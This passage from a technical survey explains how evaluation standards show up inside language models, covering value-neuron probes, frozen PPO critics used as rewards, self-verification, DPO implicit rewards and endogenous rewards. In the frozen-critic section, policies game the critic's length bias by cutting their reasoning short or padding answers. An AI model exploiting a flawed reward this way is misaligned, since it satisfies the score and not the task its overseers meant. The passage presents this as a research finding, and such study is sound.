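The evaluators influenced the six smaller models even less directly, because DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the same 800,000 examples without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps solved 47.0 percent. A model can therefore conform well to a standard without receiving a score during training, by imitating outputs that were selected using that standard.

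The language reward gives a hint of what R1 retained. It is the fraction of words that are in the target language, which a short program could compute for any language. All the training questions were in Chinese or English, and Guo and colleagues report that R1 may reason and reply in English when a question is in another language. We would expect this if R1 had learned a habit covering those two languages rather than the general rule, although the team suspects that the base model, trained mostly on Chinese and English text, is partly responsible.

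### Value neurons

A policy could still have developed an internal critic. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for one in several models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most of their experiments use the SimpleRL-Zoo versions of Qwen-2.5, which other researchers had trained with verifiable rewards, like R1-Zero.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, as the model reads and writes. Xu and colleagues call each position in it a neuron. They left the language model unchanged and trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe learned by bootstrapping, as a critic does, from a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

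The researchers then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those it weighted least. Its accuracy barely changed even when fewer than 1 percent remained. They call the remaining positions value neurons.

The main test used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The measure was AUC, the chance that a question the model went on to answer correctly received a higher prediction than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, value neurons averaged 0.67, a probe that used the whole hidden state averaged 0.60, and asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets. Much of the early signal may therefore reflect how hard the question looks. At the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

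These results show that an outsider with the model's internal activations and a supply of graded answers can predict moderately well whether the answer will be correct. The outsider does not recover the rule that decides correctness, which is still in the answer key.

Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such a signal, but it gives no reason to expect the policy to contain V, the value of the situation, itself. In an idealised policy, the log-probability of an action is proportional to Q − V, where Q is the value of the action. Adding the same amount to Q and V leaves that difference unchanged, so any evidence that the policy contains V has to come from the experiments.

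### Setting the value neurons to zero

To test whether the model depends on these positions, the researchers set the top 1 percent of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model, which normally solves 75.2 percent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500.

| Positions set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
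| Random positions | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Positions a probe used to predict the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Positions with the largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Positions chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

The model clearly depends on something at these positions. But setting a position to zero removes everything it carries, and an accuracy of 1.2 percent looks more like the result of breaking the model than of removing only its estimate of how well it is doing.

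A further experiment addressed this objection by setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 percent on grade-school mathematics and from 82.2 to 66.2 percent on science questions. It rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another. The damage was therefore uneven. However, the intervention had done the least harm in layer 2, and a factual answer takes far fewer tokens than a worked solution, so small errors have less chance to build up.

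Xu and colleagues refer to causal evidence in their abstract but call these experiments preliminary in their discussion. They note that a probe might select different neurons given different sets of sampled responses, and that the selected positions might overlap with those where activations are unusually large. In extra tests on layer 2, removing positions with very large activations did little harm, which weakens the second worry, at least for that layer. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent replication that improved their understanding of the results.

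None of these tests changed the value estimate alone to see whether the model's choices changed accordingly. Such a test would be needed to show that the model uses the estimate. Xu and colleagues name this kind of steering as a next step.

### Dopamine neurons

The same study also looked for a signal of surprise. After each paragraph of a response, the researchers had the model finish the answer several times to estimate its chance of success. The change in this estimate between paragraphs is the one-step surprise δ that a critic computes during training. A second probe learned to predict δ from the hidden states, and a small share of the positions was again enough. The researchers call these positions dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards. One such neuron, in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made an error.

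The average relationship was weaker than these examples suggest. The rank correlation between prediction and surprise averaged 0.28 (1 would be a perfect ranking) across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, even though the experiments included only paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3.

The probe's signal was still useful for choosing what the model wrote. For each paragraph, the researchers had the model write four candidates and kept the one the probe scored highest. Across three models, this solved 72.3 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1 percent when they picked a candidate at random. As with PPO-MCTS, an evaluator improved on the policy's ordinary choices, but this one used the policy's own hidden states. The policy evidently contained information about its progress that it did not fully use when writing, although the probe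 had also been trained on many graded attempts that the policy had not seen.

### Whether the signal came from reward training

Xu and colleagues also trained value probes on the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and compared the positions they found with those in two models that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

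| Top 1 percent of positions in | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Base model and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 |
| Base model and PPO-Zero | 0.290 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 |
| Two random sets | 0.005 |

An overlap of 0.283 means that the base model shares about 44 percent of its value neurons with the reward-trained model, compared with 1 percent by chance. Each reward-trained model also shares more value neurons with the base model than with the other reward-trained model. This suggests that both inherited these positions from the base model and then changed in different ways. Reward training probably did not create the signal, since a probe finds it in the same places beforehand.

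The comparison covers one base model and examines the signal's location, not its accuracy. Reward training may have sharpened the estimate or made the policy rely on it more. But the evidence suggests that the estimate originated in ordinary text prediction, where judging a question's difficulty could help a model predict what comes next. The study did not examine R1 or any model larger than 32 billion parameters. If R1 contains a similar estimate, its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, probably already had it before reward training began.

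## A mathematics critic frozen and used as the reward

A probe can recover a rough estimate of success from a policy's activations, but a PPO critic is a whole network trained to make that estimate. Developers usually delete the critic after training or, like DeepSeek, train without one because critics are bad at predicting whether long reasoning will succeed. To see how much of the verifier's standard a critic had learned, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, froze one, removed the verifier from training, and used the critic's output as the policy's only reward.

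They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, on 45,000 worked solutions. They then ran ordinary PPO on mathematics problems for 800 steps, using a verifier that compared each final answer with a reference answer. The policy and the critic were separate networks. The experiment uses the policy from step 700 and the critic from step 800, which had trained on another 100 steps of the policy's answers.

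### Why the critic estimates a probability

With γ = λ = 1 and a single reward at the end, the critic has the same training target at every token, namely the final reward R, which is 1 or 0. Let p be the probability that the policy, continuing from the current text, ends with a correct answer. If the critic outputs V, its expected squared error is

E[(V − R)²] = (V − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on V, and it is smallest when V = p. If the policy reaches the same half-finished solution ten times and succeeds seven times, the targets are seven 1s and three 0s, and the best single prediction is 0.7. *TPPO* and *EasyPPO* (2026) start from the same result.

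*TPPO* also derives how this probability should change with each new token. In terms of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), the rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the token in responses that succeed / its probability in responses that fail),

where both probabilities are for responses that share the text so far. If the odds are even and a token is twice as likely in responses that succeed, p rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

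Midway through a solution, p still depends on what the policy does next. At the last token of a finished answer, the policy has nothing left to do, so the critic's ideal output is the verifier's verdict. The critic has to estimate that verdict without ever receiving the reference answer.

Real critics approach this ideal slowly. A common measure of progress is explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic's predictions account for. For Li and colleagues' critic, it rose from −32 at the start to about 0.55. While explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's prediction makes the updates noisier. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that learned critics can have this effect when rewards are sparse.

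Li and colleagues attribute much of the instability of critic-based training to making several updates on each batch of responses. Training failed in 23 of their 29 runs that did this, and in 8 of the 45 that made a single update per batch. The runs also differed in their starting policies, length limits and rewards, so this evidence is only suggestive. *EasyPPO* instead treats stabilising the critic as the key to stable training.

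### How well the critic ranks answers

The frozen critic scored a correct answer above a wrong one 96 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.96) on answers from the policy at steps 700 to 800. On answers from the policy at steps 100 to 200, its AUC was 0.94.

A critic could score well on this measure just by recognising which problems are hard, so Li and colleagues also compared different answers to the same problem. Averaged over policies from ten points in training, the frozen critic's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.58 for a rule that preferred the shorter answer. Some of these comparisons were easy because many responses hit the length limit, and those were rarely correct. Among finished answers alone, its AUC was 0.75. The critic had therefore learned something about correctness itself, but much less than one would infer from the 0.96.

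The same distinction matters when the critic sees only part of the reasoning. The researchers cut off 1,024 responses at various lengths and had the critic predict whether each full response would be correct.

| Tokens visible | AUC over all problems | AUC within a problem, unfinished responses only |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

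After 256 tokens, the critic could predict which problems the policy was likely to solve but could barely predict which attempts would succeed. By 4,096 tokens, it could rank attempts that had not yet reached an answer, although only 30 problems still had suitable attempts to compare.

A critic may be fairly good at ranking attempts and still do no better than chance at finding the step where one goes wrong. *TPPO* restarted an 8-billion-parameter policy many times from points along its responses to measure its true chance of success at each one. An ordinary PPO critic correctly predicted whether that chance would rise or fall between neighbouring points 50 percent of the time early in training, and 46 percent later. In one response, the chance of success fell by 0.99 when the policy wrongly declared x = 0 to be the only solution, while the critic's estimate rose slightly.

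### The critic as the only reward

A baseline's errors mainly add noise, but when the critic's score becomes the reward, its errors become part of the evaluation standard.

The critic's most damaging error was scoring long answers lower than equally correct short ones. Among correct answers, the average score fell from 0.92 for the shortest to 0.61 for the longest that stayed within the limit. Long answers were more often wrong, which partly justified a lower average score for them overall.

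Li and colleagues first used the raw score as the reward, in a run with an earlier policy and critic. Within 100 steps the policy had shortened its responses by 73 percent and largely stopped reasoning. The average reward ended up 0.70 above the true success rate, and by step 230 accuracy on test problems had fallen by 32 points.

They then subtracted a correction b(ℓ) that depends on response length ℓ. To estimate it, they measured how scores changed with length separately for correct and wrong answers, then averaged the two trends. This preserves the legitimate score difference between correct and wrong answers. The table compares runs with different correction strengths, all starting from the step-700 policy, which scored 21.2 percent on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition.

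| Reward | Highest AIME 2026 score | Final score | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier (supervised PPO) | 25.0% | 21.7% | Almost none |
| Critic's score, uncorrected | 23.8% | 17.1% | −35% |
| Critic's score, weak correction | 24.2% | 22.1% | −4% |
| Critic's score, moderate correction | 25.4% | 19.6% | +13% |
| Critic's score, full correction | 29.2% | 16.2% | +34% |
| Critic's yes-or-no verdict, mean of three runs | 25.7% | 21.2% | −2% to −7% |

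With the full correction, the policy rose above supervised PPO and then lost everything it had gained. Its responses grew longer until 97 percent hit the length limit. By step 250 the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. Its peak score is the best of many noisy tests, but it remained the highest after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests in each run.

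The cause of the temporary gain is unclear because the correction changed both accuracy and length. The decline is easier to explain. The correction removed the length trend only on average, and rewarding every small rise in the score encourages the policy to exploit whatever trend is left.

The yes-or-no version removes most of that incentive:

reward = 1 if V − b(ℓ) > 0.5215, and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues set the threshold using 512 answers the verifier had marked, so that the critic accepted the same share as the verifier. The two agreed on 93.4 percent of those answers. Corrected scores of 0.6 and 0.9 now receive the same reward, so the policy gains nothing by raising an accepted answer's score. All three runs stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

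### How close the match was

Li and colleagues conclude that the yes-or-no critic matched supervised PPO. In a separate evaluation on four sets of problems, a policy trained with the critic averaged 41.1 percent and one trained with the verifier averaged 41.8 percent. But both started at 40.0 percent, so training with the verifier added only 1.8 points in this stage. With a gain that small, the test could hardly have distinguished a good reward from a mediocre one.

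The training problems allow a clearer comparison, because each step uses 1,024 responses. Supervised PPO raised the success rate on them from 52.2 to 55.8 percent, while training with the frozen critic raised it from about 52 to between 53 and 54 percent. The share of answers the critic accepted exceeded the share that were correct by up to one percentage point at the start and by about five points by step 300. Its ranking of answers hardly changed, so the excess came mainly from the fixed threshold. When the verifier supplied the reward for a random half of the responses, the overall excess was only 1.3 points.

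*Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses the verifier more selectively. Its policy proposes ideas for improving machine-learning programs, and a frozen critic predicts 16 times whether each idea will help. If at most three predictions disagree with the majority, the majority prediction becomes the reward. Otherwise, the system actually tests the idea.

### A copy fitted to one policy's answers

The method still depends on labels from an earlier stage, although the paper calls it "reward-free". The verifier had marked 563,200 answers before the critic replaced it. Those verdicts trained the critic, and the critic's verdicts then trained the policy. The reference answers that define the standard stayed in the dataset, and the policy learned from the critic's approximation of that standard.

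Some of that copy may be memorised from particular problems. The 563,200 answers came from drawing a problem 70,400 times from a set of about 17,000 and marking eight answers per draw, so the critic was trained on each problem roughly four times. It could have learned which answers tend to be right for a familiar problem as well as how to recognise sound reasoning.

The frozen critic also works best on responses like those it learned from. Li and colleagues limited training responses to 4,096 tokens, which left about half of them unfinished. After they refitted the length correction and threshold, the critic still worked, and the policy trained with it averaged 47.6 percent on two competition sets, against 46.6 percent for supervised PPO with the same limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1 percent of responses finished, and only 21 percent of the responses that scored above the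 usual threshold were correct. Training with this limit raised the success rate within it, but accuracy fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent when the policy had room to reason.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, measured a similar limit in a model that refines all the words of a response together. They used a fixed critic to compute a single direction of improvement and moved the policy along it. On Game24, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose by 4.4 points at half the distance that a full training run covers, but the gain had disappeared at the full distance. On Countdown, a related puzzle, a gain of 3.9 points remained. The distance a policy can safely follow a frozen critic therefore depends on the task.

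The frozen-critic experiment covers one model family, at one size, on mathematics. With the frozen critic as the reward, a 300-step run took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388, but the PPO run that produced the critic took about 900. The saving therefore matters mainly to someone who would have trained the critic anyway or can reuse it several times.

### Critics that reason before they score

The critic in that experiment produces its number in a single pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) suspect that this is too little computation to judge a long argument. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often one fixed policy would succeed, and the larger ones were not reliably better.

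The alternative is a generative critic, a language model that writes an assessment of a partial solution and then scores it from 0 to 10. Its instructions include the policy's size and recent average success rate. It learns from the reward 1 − (R − V)², where V is its score divided by 10 and R is the policy's actual result, so its expected reward is highest when V matches its estimate of the probability that the policy will succeed. These critics did improve with size. Given eight possible next steps, the generative critic picked the best one 33 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an ordinary critic and 12.5 percent for chance.

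The researchers also tried GPT-5, a much stronger model, without training it for the task. Its mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when given the information about the policy, compared with 0.051 for the trained generative critic. GPT-5 may well have been able to follow the mathematics, but it had not learned how often this policy recovers from a weak start or spoils a good one. A model could understand the verifier's standard perfectly and still lack that information.

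During the policy's training, the verifier still provided every reward and λ was 1, so the generative critic served only as a baseline. The policy averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 percent for PPO with an ordinary pre-trained critic. Two further runs of PPO with the ordinary critic scored 50.9 and 51.2 percent, which makes the lead look smaller, and each training step with the generative critic used about 2.1 times the resources of a PPO step. A person can read the critic's written assessments to see its reasons for a score, but these assessments are not part of the deployed policy.

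### One model that solves and checks

Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, put the evaluator into the policy itself. Training without a critic already produces large numbers of marked answers. They used these to train the same model on a second task, in which it reads a problem and a solution and answers the question "Is this solution correct?" The combined objective is

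reasoning objective + c × checking objective,

where c sets the weight on checking. After training, the model writes many solutions to a problem and the probability it gives to "Yes" becomes each solution's score. A program adds up the scores of solutions that share a final answer and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With 512 solutions per problem, this method was about 4 points more accurate on MATH500 than asking a model trained only to reason to check its own work. It also needed up to 32 times fewer solutions to reach the same accuracy. An ordinary PPO critic could also score solutions, but less effectively. Unlike the critic that guides text generation in PPO-MCTS, this evaluator needs no second network at deployment.

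Improving performance on one task can reduce it on the other. With GRPO, raising c increased checking accuracy from about 50 percent (chance on the balanced test) to about 80 percent but lowered problem-solving accuracy from about 54 to 35 percent. A related method that compares each answer with the average of the others balanced the two tasks better, and its problem-solving was best at c = 1.

The 50 percent figure suggests that a policy can learn from a verifier's verdicts without learning to judge solutions itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training some models only to solve problems and others only to judge solutions. The judging test used solutions written by a different model.

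| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The two smaller models solved problems equally well whether they were trained to solve or to judge, but training them to solve barely improved their judging or made it worse. In the largest model, training to solve improved judging almost as much as training to judge did. The researchers emphasise the asymmetry between the two kinds of training, but their figures do not establish whether it persists in larger models.

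The value probes described earlier predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did, so a model that gives a poor verdict when asked may still contain information that an outsider could recover from its activations.

Chen and colleagues also looked for signs that a model uses its ability to judge while solving a problem. They inserted mistakes into partly written solutions and had each model continue. The model trained to judge reached the correct answer considerably more often than the one trained to solve. It may have been checking its work as it wrote, but practice at judging might instead have taught it to correct common mistakes by habit.

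## Reading a reward back out of a language model's probabilities

The value probes and the frozen critic could judge answers only because researchers had trained them on graded examples. In theory, researchers can recover the standard from some language models without grades. If developers train a model with a penalty for drifting from its reference model, and training finds the best possible policy, a short calculation on the two models' probabilities gives the rewards, apart from a constant for each prompt.

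### The best policy under a drift penalty

Let r(x, y) be the reward for a complete response y to a prompt x. Training with a drift penalty tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets how much drifting costs. The policy that maximises this expression is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

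where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, much as MPO reweights sampled actions by the critic's scores.

To check that nothing does better, take the logarithm and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the original expression gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and β log Z(x) is the highest penalised reward possible on that prompt.

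The equation for r also lets an outsider work backwards from the model's probabilities to the reward. The part that depends on the response, β log(π*/π_ref), is the implicit reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model, but it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1.

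| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Trained probability | Log-ratio to reference | Log of trained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | −1.03 | −1.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | −0.64 |

The log-ratios rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do, but the trained policy's own log-probabilities don't. B's log-probability is only 0.49 higher than A's because the reference model gave A a higher probability than B. A larger initial difference can even leave the two in the wrong order. If the reference probabilities of A and B had been 0.6 and 0.1, A would still be more than twice as probable as B after training, although B has the higher reward.

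An outsider therefore needs both models, and also needs β to recover the size of the gaps. Without β, they can tell that C beats B by as much as B beats A, but not by how much.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this calculation into a training method, known as DPO. It starts from the usual assumption about human comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

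σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward gap of 1 means that people choose the better response 73 percent of the time. Since only the gap matters, the implicit reward can stand in for r, and Z(x) drops out. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, DPO minimises

−log σ( β log(π(y₊ | x)/π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β log(π(y₋ | x)/π_ref(y₋ | x)) )

This is the ordinary loss for training a reward model, except that the score comes from the policy's probabilities instead of a separate output. The procedure needs labelled pairs, a policy and a frozen reference model. It uses no reward model or critic, and no new responses are generated during training.

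Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update has a larger weight the more the implicit reward favors the rejected response. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the weight is about 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

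On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. These results measure conformity in what the policies write. They do not test whether the implicit reward accurately evaluates text written by someone else.

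### Rewards that no policy can tell apart

Even with two exact models and a known β, the reward cannot be fully recovered. As in the earlier two-action example, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged, here because Z(x) absorbs the constant. An outsider can therefore learn which of two answers about tax law received the higher reward, but not whether the tax answers received higher rewards than the poems. The missing quantity, β log Z(x), is the value of the prompt under the best policy. A critic would try to estimate that value at the start of a response.

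More information disappears when the reward can arrive at any token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that in an optimal policy the log-ratio for a single token a, written after text s and producing text s′, is

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the value of a piece of text under the best policy, with the drift penalty included. The right-hand side has the same form as the one-step surprise that PPO computes from its critic. Only the change in value appears, so any reward that moves credit from one token to another without changing the total gives the same log-ratios. Researchers call such changes reward shaping.

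Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" and then always writes a full stop. One evaluator awards a point as soon as the model writes "yes". Another awards the point for "yes" only after the full stop. Both produce the same best policy, in which the log-ratio of "yes" is 1/β higher than that of "no" and the log-ratio of the full stop is zero. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the developers scored each step of the reasoning or only the finished answer.

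A small β also makes the rewards harder to recover from samples. With β = 0.1 in the three-response example, C has a probability of 0.99993, while B appears about once in 15,000 samples and A about once in 190 million. The exact log-probabilities would still give the right rewards, but an outsider who could only collect samples would almost certainly never see A. As β approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 1, and the policy shows only that C has the highest reward. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 then become indistinguishable from 1, 0 and 2 or from 0, 0 and 100.

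Some of the GRPO variants described earlier drop the drift penalty, so the formula has no β. The log-ratio between such a policy and its starting point still shows what training made more likely, but its size depends on factors such as the learning rate and when the developers stopped training.

### How the implicit reward performs on real models

Real training stops short of the optimum and covers a tiny fraction of possible responses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained two versions of the same language model on the same preference pairs with the same loss. One version computed its score with a linear layer on top of the model's hidden state, as an ordinary reward model does. The other used the log-ratio, as DPO does.

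In a small controlled experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, labeled as preferred for training, and four that disagreed. The linear layer and the log-ratio both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the linear layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-ratio ranked only about 2 percent correctly. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the log-ratio had reversed the preference almost entirely for the new wordings.

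The larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Linear layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from a different set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
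| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio did worse on ordinary chat and failed on mathematics in an unfamiliar form. But after training on chat, it was 10 points better at judging mathematics and code, a result Razin and colleagues don't explain. The paper's title is therefore a little too broad, though the log-ratio is clearly weak on new wording.

Their explanation is that next-token probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of one token, it lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, including ones that mean the same thing. The effect is strongest where hidden states are similar, as they tend to be for text with similar meaning. Raising the probability of an agreeing response can therefore lower the probability of its paraphrases, and lowering the probability of a disagreeing response can raise the probability of its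 paraphrases. A linear layer avoids this competition because it scores the hidden state of the whole response, so a paraphrase with a similar hidden state gets a similar score.

The researchers prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses with hidden states held fixed. Training never changes the gap in implicit reward between two tokens that were absent from the training data, so accuracy on such tokens stays at 50 percent. The pattern still appeared in the larger experiments, where all the weights could change.

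Rewording affects ordinary reward models too, as the drop from 75.2 to 66.5 percent shows. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) suggests a general reason. Changing any token creates a text that the reward model has probably never seen, so the model always has to generalise.

Another possible explanation was that the log-ratio version's task is harder, because the same network must both judge answers and produce them. Razin and colleagues tested this using routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. On new graphs, the log-ratio told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly better than the linear layer's 98.0 percent, even though the same model could not write a single correct route.

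Because the implicit reward is a log-ratio, it can rank a correct route above a wrong one even when the model almost never writes the correct route. If training raises the correct route's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion, its implicit reward rises by β log 3, enough to rank it above a wrong route whose probability did not change. The evaluation standard can then be recovered from the model's probabilities even though its outputs do not meet that standard.

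These experiments are close to the best case for recovering a standard from a deployed model. The researchers had the exact reference model and knew β, and training had fitted the log-ratio directly to the preferences. PPO and GRPO don't fit the log-ratio to anything, so under those methods it is accurate only to the extent that training reaches the optimum.

### The claim that every language model contains a reward

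*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that any model trained to predict text already contains a general-purpose reward, called the endogenous reward. It requires no preference data or reference model.

The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. One method assumes that an expert picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and α controls how random the choices are. It then looks for values of Q that make the expert's recorded choices as probable as possible. A language model also turns scores, called logits, into probabilities through an exponential, and it is trained to make recorded text as probable as possible. The two problems are the same, so the model's logits are a valid solution for Q. Subtracting the value of the next situation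 from Q then gives a reward for each token.

Added up over a whole response, the result is much simpler than the derivation:

reward of response = α × log-probability of response + a term that depends only on the prompt

Comparing two responses by their endogenous reward therefore means checking which one the model assigns the higher probability. The final column of the worked example shows this comparison, where the gap between A and B is 0.49 instead of 1. If the model has been through reward training, this score combines the effects of that training with the probabilities the model assigned beforehand.

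The mathematics is sound, but Li and colleagues' interpretation of it treats everyone who wrote the training text as a single expert who, apart from a controlled amount of randomness, chooses the best words for one hidden reward. Text from the internet comes from millions of writers with conflicting aims. In their DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues note that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but nobody wants the model to repeat it half the time. Under the endogenous reward, such a misconception can score as well as the truth.

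Li and colleagues accept that even perfect knowledge of the expert cannot identify the true reward, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. They instead prove a limit on how far the model's pairwise preference probabilities can differ from the expert's. With α = 1, the limit is half the response length multiplied by the largest error in any token's log-probability. For a response of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the limit is 2.5. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the limit guarantees nothing at this length.

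The derivation also leaves the reward of individual tokens undetermined. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in the text leaves every probability unchanged, but it changes the value assigned to that point and therefore the rewards on either side. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note this in their token-level paper. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same derivation, describes logits and Q-values as identical, but the logits are only one of many possible sets of Q-values that fit the text equally well.

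The method still does surprisingly well. On RM-Bench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked the better response higher 70.2 percent of the time. The best of four trained reward models scored 70.1 percent, and the best alternative that needed no extra training scored 64.6. The endogenous reward was strong on chat (84.7 percent) and safety (91.2) but not far above chance on mathematics (56.7) and code (53.2). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had itself undergone preference training, so these scores don't show how well the method works on a model trained only to predict text.

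The ranking also depended on the instructions in the prompt. When the instructions described academic preferences, the model picked the preferred response in 76.9 percent of academic cases and 52.6 percent of entertainment cases. With entertainment instructions, the figures were 30.4 and 72.1 percent. Li and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, which it is for building a reward model. But it makes it harder to find out what standard shaped a model, because the same weights yield a different standard for every instruction.

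Li and colleagues also used the endogenous reward to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on its own scores. Its average over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. Since the reward is the model's own log-probability, this training mostly makes the model favor answers that were already its most probable. The tests sampled answers with some randomness, so part of the gain may come from reducing that randomness, as it did in the text-generation experiments with PPO-MCTS. A second round would add nothing, because the new policy is already the best one for the reward extracted from it. The researchers also warn that a model trained this way may reinforce its own biases.

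### Inferring a reward from samples of text

Outsiders can often see a model's text but not its probabilities. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a reward without those probabilities. They used PPO, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, to train two small Pythia models (70 and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. They then paired outputs from before and after training and fitted a linear layer on the original model's hidden states to score the later, non-toxic outputs higher.

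The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 percent for the larger. The researchers also used these rewards to train fresh copies of the models. On one test, the smaller model's probability of writing something toxic was 12.4 percent before reward training, 6.7 percent after training with the original classifier and 6.2 percent after training with the recovered reward. The larger model's results are less informative because the original training barely lowered its probability, from 23.7 to 22.2 percent.

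It is hard to say how much of this accuracy came from the trained policies. The procedure selected its examples partly by whether they were toxic, so the researchers had already specified which quality to look for. The recovered rewards were also slightly more accurate than the classifier that supplied the original reward, so they were not a faithful copy of it.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions of the smaller model's reward classified the sentences about equally well, yet some gave large penalties for toxicity and others gave large rewards for harmless text. Every version came from the same experiment with one classifier, so they differ because the data didn't determine a single reward, not because people disagree. The researchers, however, welcome this variety as a reflection of differing human preferences.

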